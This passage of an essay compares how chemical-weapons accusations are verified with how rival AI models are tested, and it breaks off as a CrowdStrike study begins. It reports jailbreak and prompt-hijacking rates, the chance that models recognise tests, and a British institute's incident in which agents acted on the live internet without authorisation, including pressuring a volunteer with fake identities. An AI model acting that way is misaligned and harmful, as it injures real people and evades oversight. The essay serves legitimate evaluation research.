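2. They seal each container, and everyone who handles it afterwards signs for it. This chain of custody guards against someone swapping or spiking the sample on the way.
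3. They divide the material. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, a guide to work on site, has inspectors splitting a sample into eight portions. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state keep some of the material, so it can expose inspectors who falsify a result.
4. If the samples need further analysis, they go to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands, where staff give them new codes and add two decoys. A blank contains none of the suspected chemical, and a control sample contains a known one. Slides by Havva Atas show the real sample, the blank and the control going out together. A laboratory that reports poison in the blank has dirty equipment or is inventing results. One that misses the chemical in the control could have missed it in the real sample too.
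5. At least two laboratories that the OPCW has approved, known as designated laboratories, analyse the samples separately. This guards against one laboratory's blunder, and against a government that leans on its own scientists.
6. The OPCW tests the laboratories long before any dispute. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the tests cover the handling of samples, the analysis, the chain of custody and the reporting. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails. Defence Connect's *DST pursues technology to eliminate chemical weapons* quotes a scientist at an Australian laboratory as saying that one later failure costs it its status for blood and urine samples.
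7. The OPCW compares the results and reports them to its member states, which can question the method as well as the conclusion.

Agreement between laboratories is strong evidence of what a sample contains. If two laboratories each wrongly report sarin in one clean sample in fifty, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly report it in the same clean sample only once in 2,500. But if someone added sarin before the inspectors received the sample, both laboratories will correctly report sarin, and testing by more laboratories won't reveal the tampering. Only the chain of custody protects against such tampering, and in a war it often starts late.

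A negative result from an old or badly stored sample doesn't show that the chemical was never there, because chemical warfare agents break down. The OPCW has asked its scientific advisers how long stored samples keep giving credible results.

### Yellow Rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces in South-East Asia of using toxins as weapons. Refugees, many of them Hmong from the mountains of Laos, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, followed by vomiting, bleeding and deaths. The Soviet Union flatly denied the charge (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, *Yellow Rain*, 1987), but the United States was still repeating it in 1987.

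*Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces* (Pringle, 1984) reports that the first physical evidence was a leaf and a stem from Cambodia. Chester Mirocha, a plant scientist at the University of Minnesota, found trichothecenes on them, poisons that a common fungus makes. His laboratory produced most of the positive results, and chemists eventually reported the toxins in samples from 17 alleged attacks.

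Other laboratories could not reproduce Mirocha's positive results. The US Army's chemists tested dozens of samples and found no trichothecenes, and the British government's laboratory at Porton Down found none either. A modest error rate would also produce a few positives among many tests. If a laboratory wrongly reports a toxin in 5 per cent of clean samples (an invented figure), it will report about four positives in a batch of eighty clean ones, and the chance of at least one is about 98 per cent. Sending Mirocha's laboratory enough clean samples, without saying which were clean, would have shown how often it reported false positives.

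Even if the positive results were correct, they might not have been evidence of an attack. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found about as much toxin on plants elsewhere in the region as on the leaves with yellow spots. American officials had announced the charge before anyone had established the normal level of toxin in the region.

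Under the microscope, the yellow material in samples from more than thirty alleged attacks consisted mainly of pollen. The grains were empty shells because the protein inside had been digested, as it is when bees eat pollen, and some of the spots contained bee hairs. In 1984 Meselson and Thomas Seeley, an entomologist at Yale, went to Thailand, found what they called the first evidence that the region's honey bees defecate in mass flights, and concluded that yellow rain was bee faeces.

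A State Department official called this "pure speculation" in The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy* and said the government had other evidence, including blood and urine from alleged attack sites. Some officials suggested that the attackers had mixed their toxin with pollen. Distillations points out that this would mean the Soviet Union had imported tons of digested pollen from South-East Asia and then sent it back as a weapon that is hard to spread.

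The bees explain the yellow spots but not the deaths. Critics attribute the deaths to diseases such as cholera and dysentery, which is plausible but hard to check forty years later. Many Hmong survivors still say that aircraft attacked them, and they resent outsiders attributing it all to insects. In 2007, after reviewing a large body of declassified files, Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer concluded that the evidence strongly supported some use of chemical or biological weapons, though they could not be certain. The US government has never withdrawn the accusation.

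The specific charge, that the Soviet Union supplied trichothecenes and that these caused the yellow spots, has nevertheless failed. It relied on material of uncertain origin, a few results, mostly from one laboratory, and too few comparisons with ordinary leaves. Moscow's denial was probably true. But an accused state can be innocent without knowing what happened, and Moscow's own theory, that American defoliation had spread a fungus-bearing elephant grass, was worse than Washington's.

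### Salisbury

In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. British government chemists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed, and the government publicly blamed Russia before any outside laboratory had checked their finding. It then invited the OPCW, whose experts took their own samples.

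Four designated laboratories analysed the samples, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). The results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The OPCW did not say who had made it or where, because Britain had asked only what it was. At Britain's request, the OPCW sent its report to every member state, including Russia, but published only a summary that left out the chemical's name.

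Two days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Moscow had obtained confidential findings from one of the laboratories, in Spiez, Switzerland. He said the laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating agent, and one of the chemicals used to make it. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* reports that he also said BZ had been in American and British arsenals and that Russia had never developed it.

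The OPCW replied that the precursor, known as 3Q, came from the control sample that its laboratory had prepared, and had nothing to do with Salisbury. Its closing statement, which Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) quotes at length, adds that two laboratories had reported 3Q and that this was in the report. If that is right, the laboratories had passed a quality test, and Lavrov presented the result as a discovery that had been suppressed. The OPCW's answer is convincing, because a control sample has to contain something the laboratories can recognise, and a chemical unrelated to the case is a sensible choice.

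Russia did have an argument, though, because the public could not see the technical report, and the OPCW, whose honesty was in question, explained the control after the complaint. The OPCW's Executive Council had also voted down Russia's proposal for a joint investigation. An inspecting body can at least prevent the dispute about controls by depositing a sealed list of them with a neutral state before the laboratories start work.

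The evidence about who carried out the poisoning came from outside the OPCW. British prosecutors charged two Russian men in September 2018 based on camera footage, travel records and traces of the poison in their London hotel room. If the OPCW had named Russia in April, before it could consider this evidence, Moscow could have used the weak attribution to attack the chemical findings.

### What was used, and who used it

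In Syria, different bodies investigated whether chemical weapons had been used and who had used them. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which began work in 2014, could report only whether someone had used a chemical as a weapon. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) recounts that the United Nations Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW in August 2015 to identify the perpetrators, and that the mechanism blamed the Syrian armed forces for some attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Findings against opposing sides are a good sign that an investigator is impartial.

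The joint mechanism ended in November 2017, after Russia cast three vetoes in the Security Council in four weeks. Arias refers to these vetoes as "disagreements". The mechanism had just blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

Part of the mechanism's case was that impurities in the sarin from Khan Shaykhun matched a sarin ingredient Syria had surrendered from its own stocks when it joined the Convention in 2013. Russia objected, correctly, that the investigators had never visited the town and had relied on samples from people in rebel territory. The mechanism's report also noted that some hospital records gave admission times before the attack. These are reasons to doubt particular witnesses and documents, but they don't explain the impurities, which a forger could have reproduced only with Syria's own ingredient or a very good copy of it.

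In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify perpetrators in Syria itself, and Arias set up the Investigation and Identification Team. Syria and Russia called the team illegal and refused to cooperate with it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. Their best argument is that the Convention does not authorise the OPCW's staff to name culprits, and that a majority changed the rules during a dispute in which it had already taken sides. Defenders reply that the Convention requires member states to oversee compliance, which they can hardly do without knowing who broke it, and that Russia had blocked the alternative.

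Arias's statement partly supports the critics. He says that the member states would never have agreed in 2018 to let the OPCW identify perpetrators in any country, and that each new case outside Syria needs its own decision. So the OPCW has a standing procedure for investigating what was used, but no standing authority outside Syria to identify who used it.

Keeping the chemical findings separate from the question of blame lets a government accept that chlorine injured people without committing itself on who released it. It also means chemists don't have to defend a reading of military flight paths. But reaching both findings takes a long time. The OPCW (2022) announced that someone had used a chlorine cylinder as a weapon in the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita in 2016, but it didn't name anyone as responsible until 2026.

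### Douma

On 7 April 2018, as government forces closed in on the rebel-held town of Douma, dozens of people died in an apartment building. A gas cylinder lay over a hole in its roof, and another lay on a bed in a building nearby. Rescue workers blamed a chlorine attack from the air. Syria and Russia said that rebels had staged it, and Syrian witnesses whom Russia brought to The Hague denied that there had been any chemical attack.

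The Fact-Finding Mission reported on 1 March 2019 that it had reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. It found no nerve agent, though many early reports had alleged one. It did not say who was responsible, but its account of the cylinders was consistent with a fall from the air.

Two months later someone leaked an engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had been in Douma. Henderson thought it more probable that people had placed both cylinders by hand. Later that year WikiLeaks published an internal protest from a second inspector, who had helped draft the mission's first report. He complained that managers had altered the report misleadingly and that the samples contained only traces of chlorine compounds. Another leaked document recorded that toxicologists consulted in June 2018 thought the victims' symptoms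 did not match chlorine exposure.

The OPCW responded in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. It said that Henderson had never belonged to the Fact-Finding Mission and had worked with incomplete information. It also said that the second man had never gone to Douma and had left before most of the analysis. Arias said that the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

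Critics say, with some justification, that this dealt with the men's standing more than their reasoning. Henderson had made a claim about metal and concrete, and whether he was formally on the team does not affect whether it was correct. The mission had commissioned its own outside engineers, who disagreed with him, but it never published a point-by-point reply. It could have printed the dissent alongside its answer, as courts do with minority opinions. Instead the dissent came out through leaks, which made it look more damning.

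The Investigation and Identification Team took up the case with different staff and two more years. In January 2023 it concluded, according to a summary by Syrians for Truth and Justice, that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders during the offensive and that 43 people had died. The team ordered new modelling of the impacts and the spread of the gas, and it examined and rejected the theory that the attack was staged. This came much closer to answering Henderson than the 2020 inquiry had.

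Nobody could examine the cylinders again. They had stayed in Syrian custody, and in 2021 the government reported that Israeli missiles had destroyed them at a military site, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). The loss may have been an accident of war, but an accused state that holds the main evidence, denies the charge and then reports the evidence destroyed can't expect much benefit of the doubt.

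Some of the testimony has changed since President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony* (Abou Rahal, 2024) reports that two doctors and a nurse said his government had forced them to mislead international investigators. In The World's *Survivors of Assad regime's chemical attacks are demanding justice* (2025), Tawfik Diab, who lost his children in the attack, said that security forces took him away ten days later and that the government made him lie. These people now live under a government that fought Assad, so they may be under pressure to say the opposite of what they said before. At the least, they have withdrawn their earlier denials, which were an important part of the case that the attack was staged.

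Chlorine dropped by a Syrian helicopter remains the best explanation of what happened in Douma. The argument over it has lasted so long partly because the OPCW treated disagreement among its own staff as a breach of confidentiality, even though it requires its laboratories to document every step.

### What access to Syria has shown

Investigators rarely get to search a country after the accused government has fallen. They did in Iraq after 2003, and found that the accusers had been wrong about the stockpile. In Syria, the search has so far supported the accusers.

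Syria declared a chemical arsenal in 2013, and other countries destroyed the chemicals it handed over. In July 2014 the American secretary of state, John Kerry, said that the deal had got "100 percent" of the chemical weapons out. But staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reported for years that they could not treat Syria's declaration as accurate or complete. Inspectors have since found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), which covers the weeks to 23 May 2026. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW has information about more than a hundred others.

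The rockets are the most important find for judging the old accusations. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some were of the type that carried sarin into Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, in an attack that killed an estimated 1,400 people and that Assad and Russia blamed on the rebels. Fadel Abdulghany writes in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that the inspectors also recovered sarin ingredients and hexamine, an additive that investigators had treated as a signature of the Syrian army's sarin. Abdulghany heads a Syrian human rights group that campaigned against Assad, so his charge of "fraud" needs support from the OPCW's fuller analysis. Still, one would expect to find such rockets in Assad's old stores if his army had fired them in 2013, and it would be strange if only the rebels had.

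Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs by November 2026. But 19 of the 26 problems that OPCW staff had raised with the original declaration were still open in May. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told *Arms Control Today* that he didn't expect a fully accurate declaration would ever be possible, partly because Israeli air strikes had hit the sites. Evidence has also gone missing under the new government, which is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo. That government has reasons to want Assad's guilt established, so the 60,000 pages it says it has handed over need the same checks as anyone else's documents.

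The new access also helped to finish the investigation of Kafr Zeita. In January 2026 the OPCW concluded that an air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder there on 1 October 2016, killing nobody but injuring 35 people whom the OPCW could name (OPCW, 2026). Its inspectors did not receive the cylinder until April 2017, so they had not controlled the chain of custody for the first six months. The team therefore had to consider whether someone could have faked the traces.

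Rust at the neck of the cylinder held seven times as much chloride as rust on the body, and a compound that forms when chlorine reacts with the paint was 21 times as concentrated there. That fits liquid chlorine pouring out of a broken top. The brass valve had lost zinc from its surface, which turns the metal red-brown. Photographs taken about fifteen hours after the attack show this colour, which later disappears under corrosion. So the cylinder had not been reused from a much earlier attack.

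The damage supported the same conclusion. A ballistics expert calculated that the cylinder hit the ground at 120 metres per second. The sides of the valley are at most 30 metres high, and a cylinder pushed over the edge would reach only about 24 metres per second. To reach 120 metres per second, it would have to fall more than 700 metres, even without air resistance.

One of the team's arguments is weaker. The team says it first saw the cylinder's design, with a metal cradle and fins, in this attack, and that Syrian forces later used it as standard. It reasons that no forger could have predicted this. But the claim about later use rests largely on the same team's earlier findings, so a reader who rejects those findings has no reason to accept this argument. The team also never visited Kafr Zeita, though it judged that little evidence would remain there after nearly ten years and heavy damage.

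In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) published a small correction. The original report had said that markings on the cylinder showed its maker had built it to hold chlorine. The correction says that the markings were included only for description and do not indicate what the cylinder contained in this attack, since such cylinders have many uses. The chemical results don't depend on the markings. The OPCW deserves credit for withdrawing an inference that helped its case.

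### Sudan

In May 2025 the US State Department announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during the country's civil war. It did not give the place, exact date or chemical. The United States imposed sanctions in June. It published no samples, laboratory results or witness statements, which is less evidence than it had offered over Yellow Rain.

Sudan's representative told the UN Security Council in July 2026 that neither his country's embassy in Washington nor the OPCW had received any proof, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Again Rejects U.S. Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). He also recalled earlier American claims about weapons that had proved unfounded. One of the best-known claims of this kind concerned Sudan. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed the al-Shifa medicines factory in Khartoum because of a soil sample that, officials said, contained an ingredient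 of the nerve agent VX. The CIA had obtained the sample secretly, and the US government never gave any of it to an independent laboratory. A chemist working for the factory's owner later tested other samples from the site and found no trace of the substance. The owner had an interest in the result too, but an independent test of part of the original sample could have settled the matter.

American allies have been cautious about the newer charge. In its October 2025 *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government expressed deep concern about "reports" of chemical weapon use in Sudan and encouraged Sudan to investigate, but did not endorse the American finding.

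The evidence that outsiders can examine has come mostly from journalists. In October 2025 France 24 published an investigation of chlorine barrels that had fallen near the al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, in September 2024. In Harding's *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used* (2026), former weapons investigators called the case "very strong" but circumstantial. Euronews' *Investigation alleges chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026) reported on another investigation the same month. So the accusation may well be true. The US government may have excellent evidence, but it has done almost nothing to help anyone else check.

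Sudan has not been a model respondent either. It set up a national committee to investigate its own army. allAfrica's *Sudan Rejects U.S. Remarks On Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reports that Sudan rejected Washington's remark that the committee was no substitute for the OPCW. A day later, Sudan said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW and had never meant the committee to replace it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). The OPCW's Executive Council is now examining the allegations. Sudan sits on that council until May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

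Chlorine gas disperses within hours, but the work on Kafr Zeita suggests an inspection would still be worthwhile. If anyone kept the barrels from al-Jaili, their paint, rust and valves may still show what they held.

### Features that carry over to other technical claims

The same safeguards can apply to a claim about software or an AI model, often more easily than to a claim about a chemical. The first is that others can repeat the test. Mirocha's results were discredited because others could not reproduce them. The chemical findings on Kafr Zeita draw on a cylinder that the OPCW still has. An accuser should keep the exact version of whatever it tested and be ready to hand over a copy. The respondent should also get a copy, just as an inspected state can keep part of a chemical sample.

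Blind controls should be more common outside chemistry. A team looking for hidden functions in a rival's software should also receive clean programs, and others with a known function planted in them, without being told which are which. It needs many clean programs to measure its false-alarm rate well. If it examines twenty and raises no false alarms, there is 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 14 per cent. Bringing that limit below 1 per cent requires about three hundred clean programs with no false alarms. Someone outside the team should hold the answer key, so that nobody can accuse the organisers of inventing it afterwards.

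Using several laboratories helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Two institutes that share a government, a set of test questions or a supplier of evidence can easily make the same mistake. At least one laboratory should be in a country whose government is willing to embarrass the accuser, and all of them should have shown their competence on problems with known answers before the dispute began.

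The investigators should also publish their method, the results that don't fit their conclusion, and the views of colleagues who disagree. Readers can then judge a dissent like Henderson's on its merits. Even when some details must stay secret, investigators can usually publish the number of tests, the controls and their reasons for rejecting another explanation.

The hardest part of the chemical weapons system to copy is a mandate agreed before the dispute. Russia joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and accepted its rules on samples and laboratories long before the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, so it had to attack a particular result rather than the rules. The team set up to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria was new and covered only that country, which gave Russia and Syria a reason to reject everything it did. Governments that want neutral checks on AI incidents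 would do best to agree on the laboratories, the controls and the question to be answered before they know which of them the next accusation will concern.

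## Testing a rival's model

An open-weight model is in some ways easier to test than a blood sample, because laboratories in rival countries can work on exact copies of it. The OPCW's safeguards need only small changes to apply to models, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already follows several of them when it tests Chinese models.

### From download to result

1. The tester fixes the exact version by publishing a hash of the weights, because a name is not enough. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre downloaded the Chinese model from the sharing site Hugging Face. It ran a compressed version, with 8 bits per weight instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. The two versions have different hashes and can give different answers. CAISI named the version but printed no hash.
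2. The tester publishes the prompts, the settings and the scoring rule, since each can move a score. On mathematics problems CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Scoring rules can matter more. On Z.ai's page for its next model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company explains that on ExploitBench, the test of building cyberattacks, it credits the model with anything it achieved in any of three "revisions". A model with an independent 30 per cent chance each time would get the credit 66 per cent of the time.
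3. The tester runs control models. One control checks the equipment: CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two public tests, which showed that its installation worked. Others should be similar models from the tester's own country, or readers can't tell a Chinese flaw from a flaw that all such models share.
4. The tester repeats each test enough times to limit the role of chance. Kimi K3 completed one simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Its true success rate could plausibly be anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.
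5. A second laboratory repeats the work. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, and a joint report with Britain's AISI later the same month gave it 24 per cent. Neither report explains the difference, so a gap of two or three points between rival models means little.

If testers publish every question, developers can train their models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. CAISI keeps some tests private for this reason. In one of them, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a public science test, close to the 91 per cent scored by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but 44 per cent on PortBench, where Opus 4.6 scored 60. DeepSeek's public scores may overstate its model's ability, or PortBench may happen to suit American models. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the questions.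 CAISI could publish a hash of the questions before testing and show the questions themselves to a laboratory that Washington doesn't control.

### Hosted copies, and models that notice a test

A tester can use a hash to identify a model file on their own disk, but not to check what runs on a developer's servers. Z.ai's service may add filters or hidden instructions, and CAISI warns that tests of the service could give different results from tests of the downloaded model, especially on safeguards. Anyone making a claim about GLM-5.2 should therefore specify whether it concerns the downloaded model or the service.

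The same problem affects the joint assessment of Kimi K3. The two institutes published it on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights, so they probably tested a hosted copy. NIST acknowledges that the hosting arrangement limited which tests they could run. AISI planned to run its own tests once the weights were public. Until someone repeats the joint tests on the released weights, people who download them can't be sure that the results apply to the model they have.

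A tester can compare a model offered as a service with its downloadable version by sending both the same few hundred prompts. If their answers differ more than those of two downloaded copies do, the service differs from the download in some way. This test would catch a crude substitution, but not a service that treats only certain customers differently. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) proposes the better remedy of keeping tamper-evident records of which model ran, with cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about its weights. Dong, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, concedes that such methods are at an early stage.

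Dong also mentions that a model, unlike a chemical sample, may recognise a test and behave differently. If it behaves better, a clean result is weaker evidence, but a bad result still counts. It may also behave worse, since a model that takes a simulation for a game may do things it would not do to real people. Testers can pose the same task twice, once as an obvious exercise and once within a convincing imitation of ordinary work, and report both results.

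### What CAISI has found

CAISI published its first full evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its revision R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The security findings were more striking. When tested with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Differences in settings are unlikely to explain a gap that large. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those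 on leading American models to follow such instructions. That figure is harder to use because CAISI's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, and a rate of 12 per cent against 1 per cent would be much less dangerous than 96 per cent against 8 per cent.

The later evaluations were more mixed.

| Model and date of report | Main finding | Finding in the developer's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Behind GPT-5 on cyber and software tasks | Ahead of GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests |
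| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models | Cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Refused none of ten tasks that involved building a cyberattack | Resisted all 31 publicly known hijacking attacks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with AISI) | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks | Ahead of GLM-5.2 on both cyber tests |

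The eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a method that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ−δ)</sup>). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales them so that every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

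The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is only roughly true. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests (97 per cent to 92, 96 to 95 and 96 to 94) but lower on hacking challenges (32 to 46).

On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model was only about two months behind. CAISI could be suspected of picking tests to suit its own conclusion, but it says it committed to its set before seeing results. That claim would be more convincing if CAISI had published the list in advance.

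The institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so the estimate is less certain. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The strongest models did so in 20 on average. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to take over. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm, so even the one complete success in ten attempts is weak evidence of how Kimi K3 would perform against a well-guarded company.

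A low score on these tests can count against a Chinese model in a comparison of quality but in its favour in an argument about danger. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to argue both that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The jailbreak results support a warning to companies that build products on DeepSeek, but the weaker hacking scores don't.

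### Choices that affect the comparison

CAISI measured what American models could do using versions without the developers' outer filters, so that refusals would not hide their abilities. To measure how well the models resisted misuse, it used the public versions, which include those filters. It tested GLM-5.2 without added filters throughout, as someone who downloads the model would run it.

Each choice is reasonable, but together they can mislead. A reader who compares the two sets of results sees American models that are both stronger and safer, but no product gives the public both the strength measured without filters and the safety measured with them. CAISI could also test the Chinese developer's own service and an American open-weight model with no filters. CAISI notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so the safeguard results show only how easily prompts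 alone can defeat those refusals.

The choice of American models matters for the same reason. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, a developer of "uncensored" models, complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with heavily protected commercial products and left out open models such as Meta's Llama. He overlooks that CAISI did include gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. But CAISI's summary gives one combined figure for the American models. A separate jailbreak figure for gpt-oss would have shown how much of the gap came from DeepSeek and how much from openness.

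CAISI's most political measurement is its "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with when it is asked about sensitive subjects. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of them in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In the earlier DeepSeek report, V3.1 agreed with 12 per cent in Chinese and 5 per cent in English, against 2 to 3 per cent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The two reports used different sets of questions, and CAISI warns against comparing their scores.

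The difference between languages is good evidence that Chinese censorship shapes these models. But Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as the older R1-0528, and less censored than R1-0528 in English. These results don't support Just Security's claim that CAISI found the alignment deepening with every new Chinese model in both English and Mandarin.

Hartford's better objection is that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. Asking models a matching set of questions about the US government's preferred accounts of its wars would show whether DeepSeek is unusual or whether most models favour whoever has power over their developers. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) makes this kind of comparison between an American model and DeepSeek.

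### A tester with an assignment

President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI's tasks include looking for "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI. Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Hartford called the report a political hit piece. Dong doesn't name CAISI but makes a related complaint that terms such as "frontier threshold" describe real risks but also serve to shut out competitors.

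The assignment has a more visible effect on which models CAISI examines than on the results. On NIST's list of the centre's work, the models with their own public assessments since September 2025 are Chinese, which gives readers a one-sided picture.

The results themselves are more credible. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was good value and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking, neither of which helps the case against Chinese AI. Anyone with enough hardware can also download the same models and check CAISI's results. Hartford is right that the DeepSeek report contains no evidence of a backdoor or of spying, but CAISI's summary doesn't allege either. He also suspects that CAISI invented a threat, but he doesn't cite a failed attempt to reproduce the jailbreak results, which he would need to support that claim.

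GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, has had more independent testing. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and rated it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own test, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, a tester who sells neither model needs to repeat the comparison.

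The finding that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking needs less corroboration. Irregular, a private security laboratory, reported that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October, which found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of writing attack code as the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Neither tester is Chinese or clearly neutral. But Z.ai, the accused company, describes on its own page how it ran ExploitBench, so it does not seem to dispute that its model can do such work.

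### The British findings on American models

On 4 August 2026, Britain's AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents running on American models had attacked real people and organisations during one of its tests. The disclosure gave outsiders a chance to judge whether AISI is even-handed.

AISI set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, running it 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

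Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). These rates are hard to compare because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so a single bad run may have led to several others. The figures also can't be used to rank American models against Chinese ones, because AISI didn't name the other five models in its post.

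AISI acknowledged that it had played a part by giving the agents open internet access, switching off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and failing to watch the runs as they happened. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. But in other runs the agent had what it needed and misbehaved anyway. AISI could not tell when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

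The disclosure embarrassed AISI itself, as well as two companies that are based in Britain's closest ally and whose cooperation AISI needs for access. That is strong evidence that the institute will publish against its own side. Just Security adds that AISI published only on American systems until 2026, and complains that this gave China "a free pass". Britain's part in the Kimi K3 assessment therefore makes that assessment more credible than one by CAISI alone, but it doesn't make the reports that CAISI wrote by itself more credible.

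### DeepSeek's code and the word "Tibet"

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 ordinary programming tasks and mentioned in the background instructions who the code was for. They used the full model's weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the answers.

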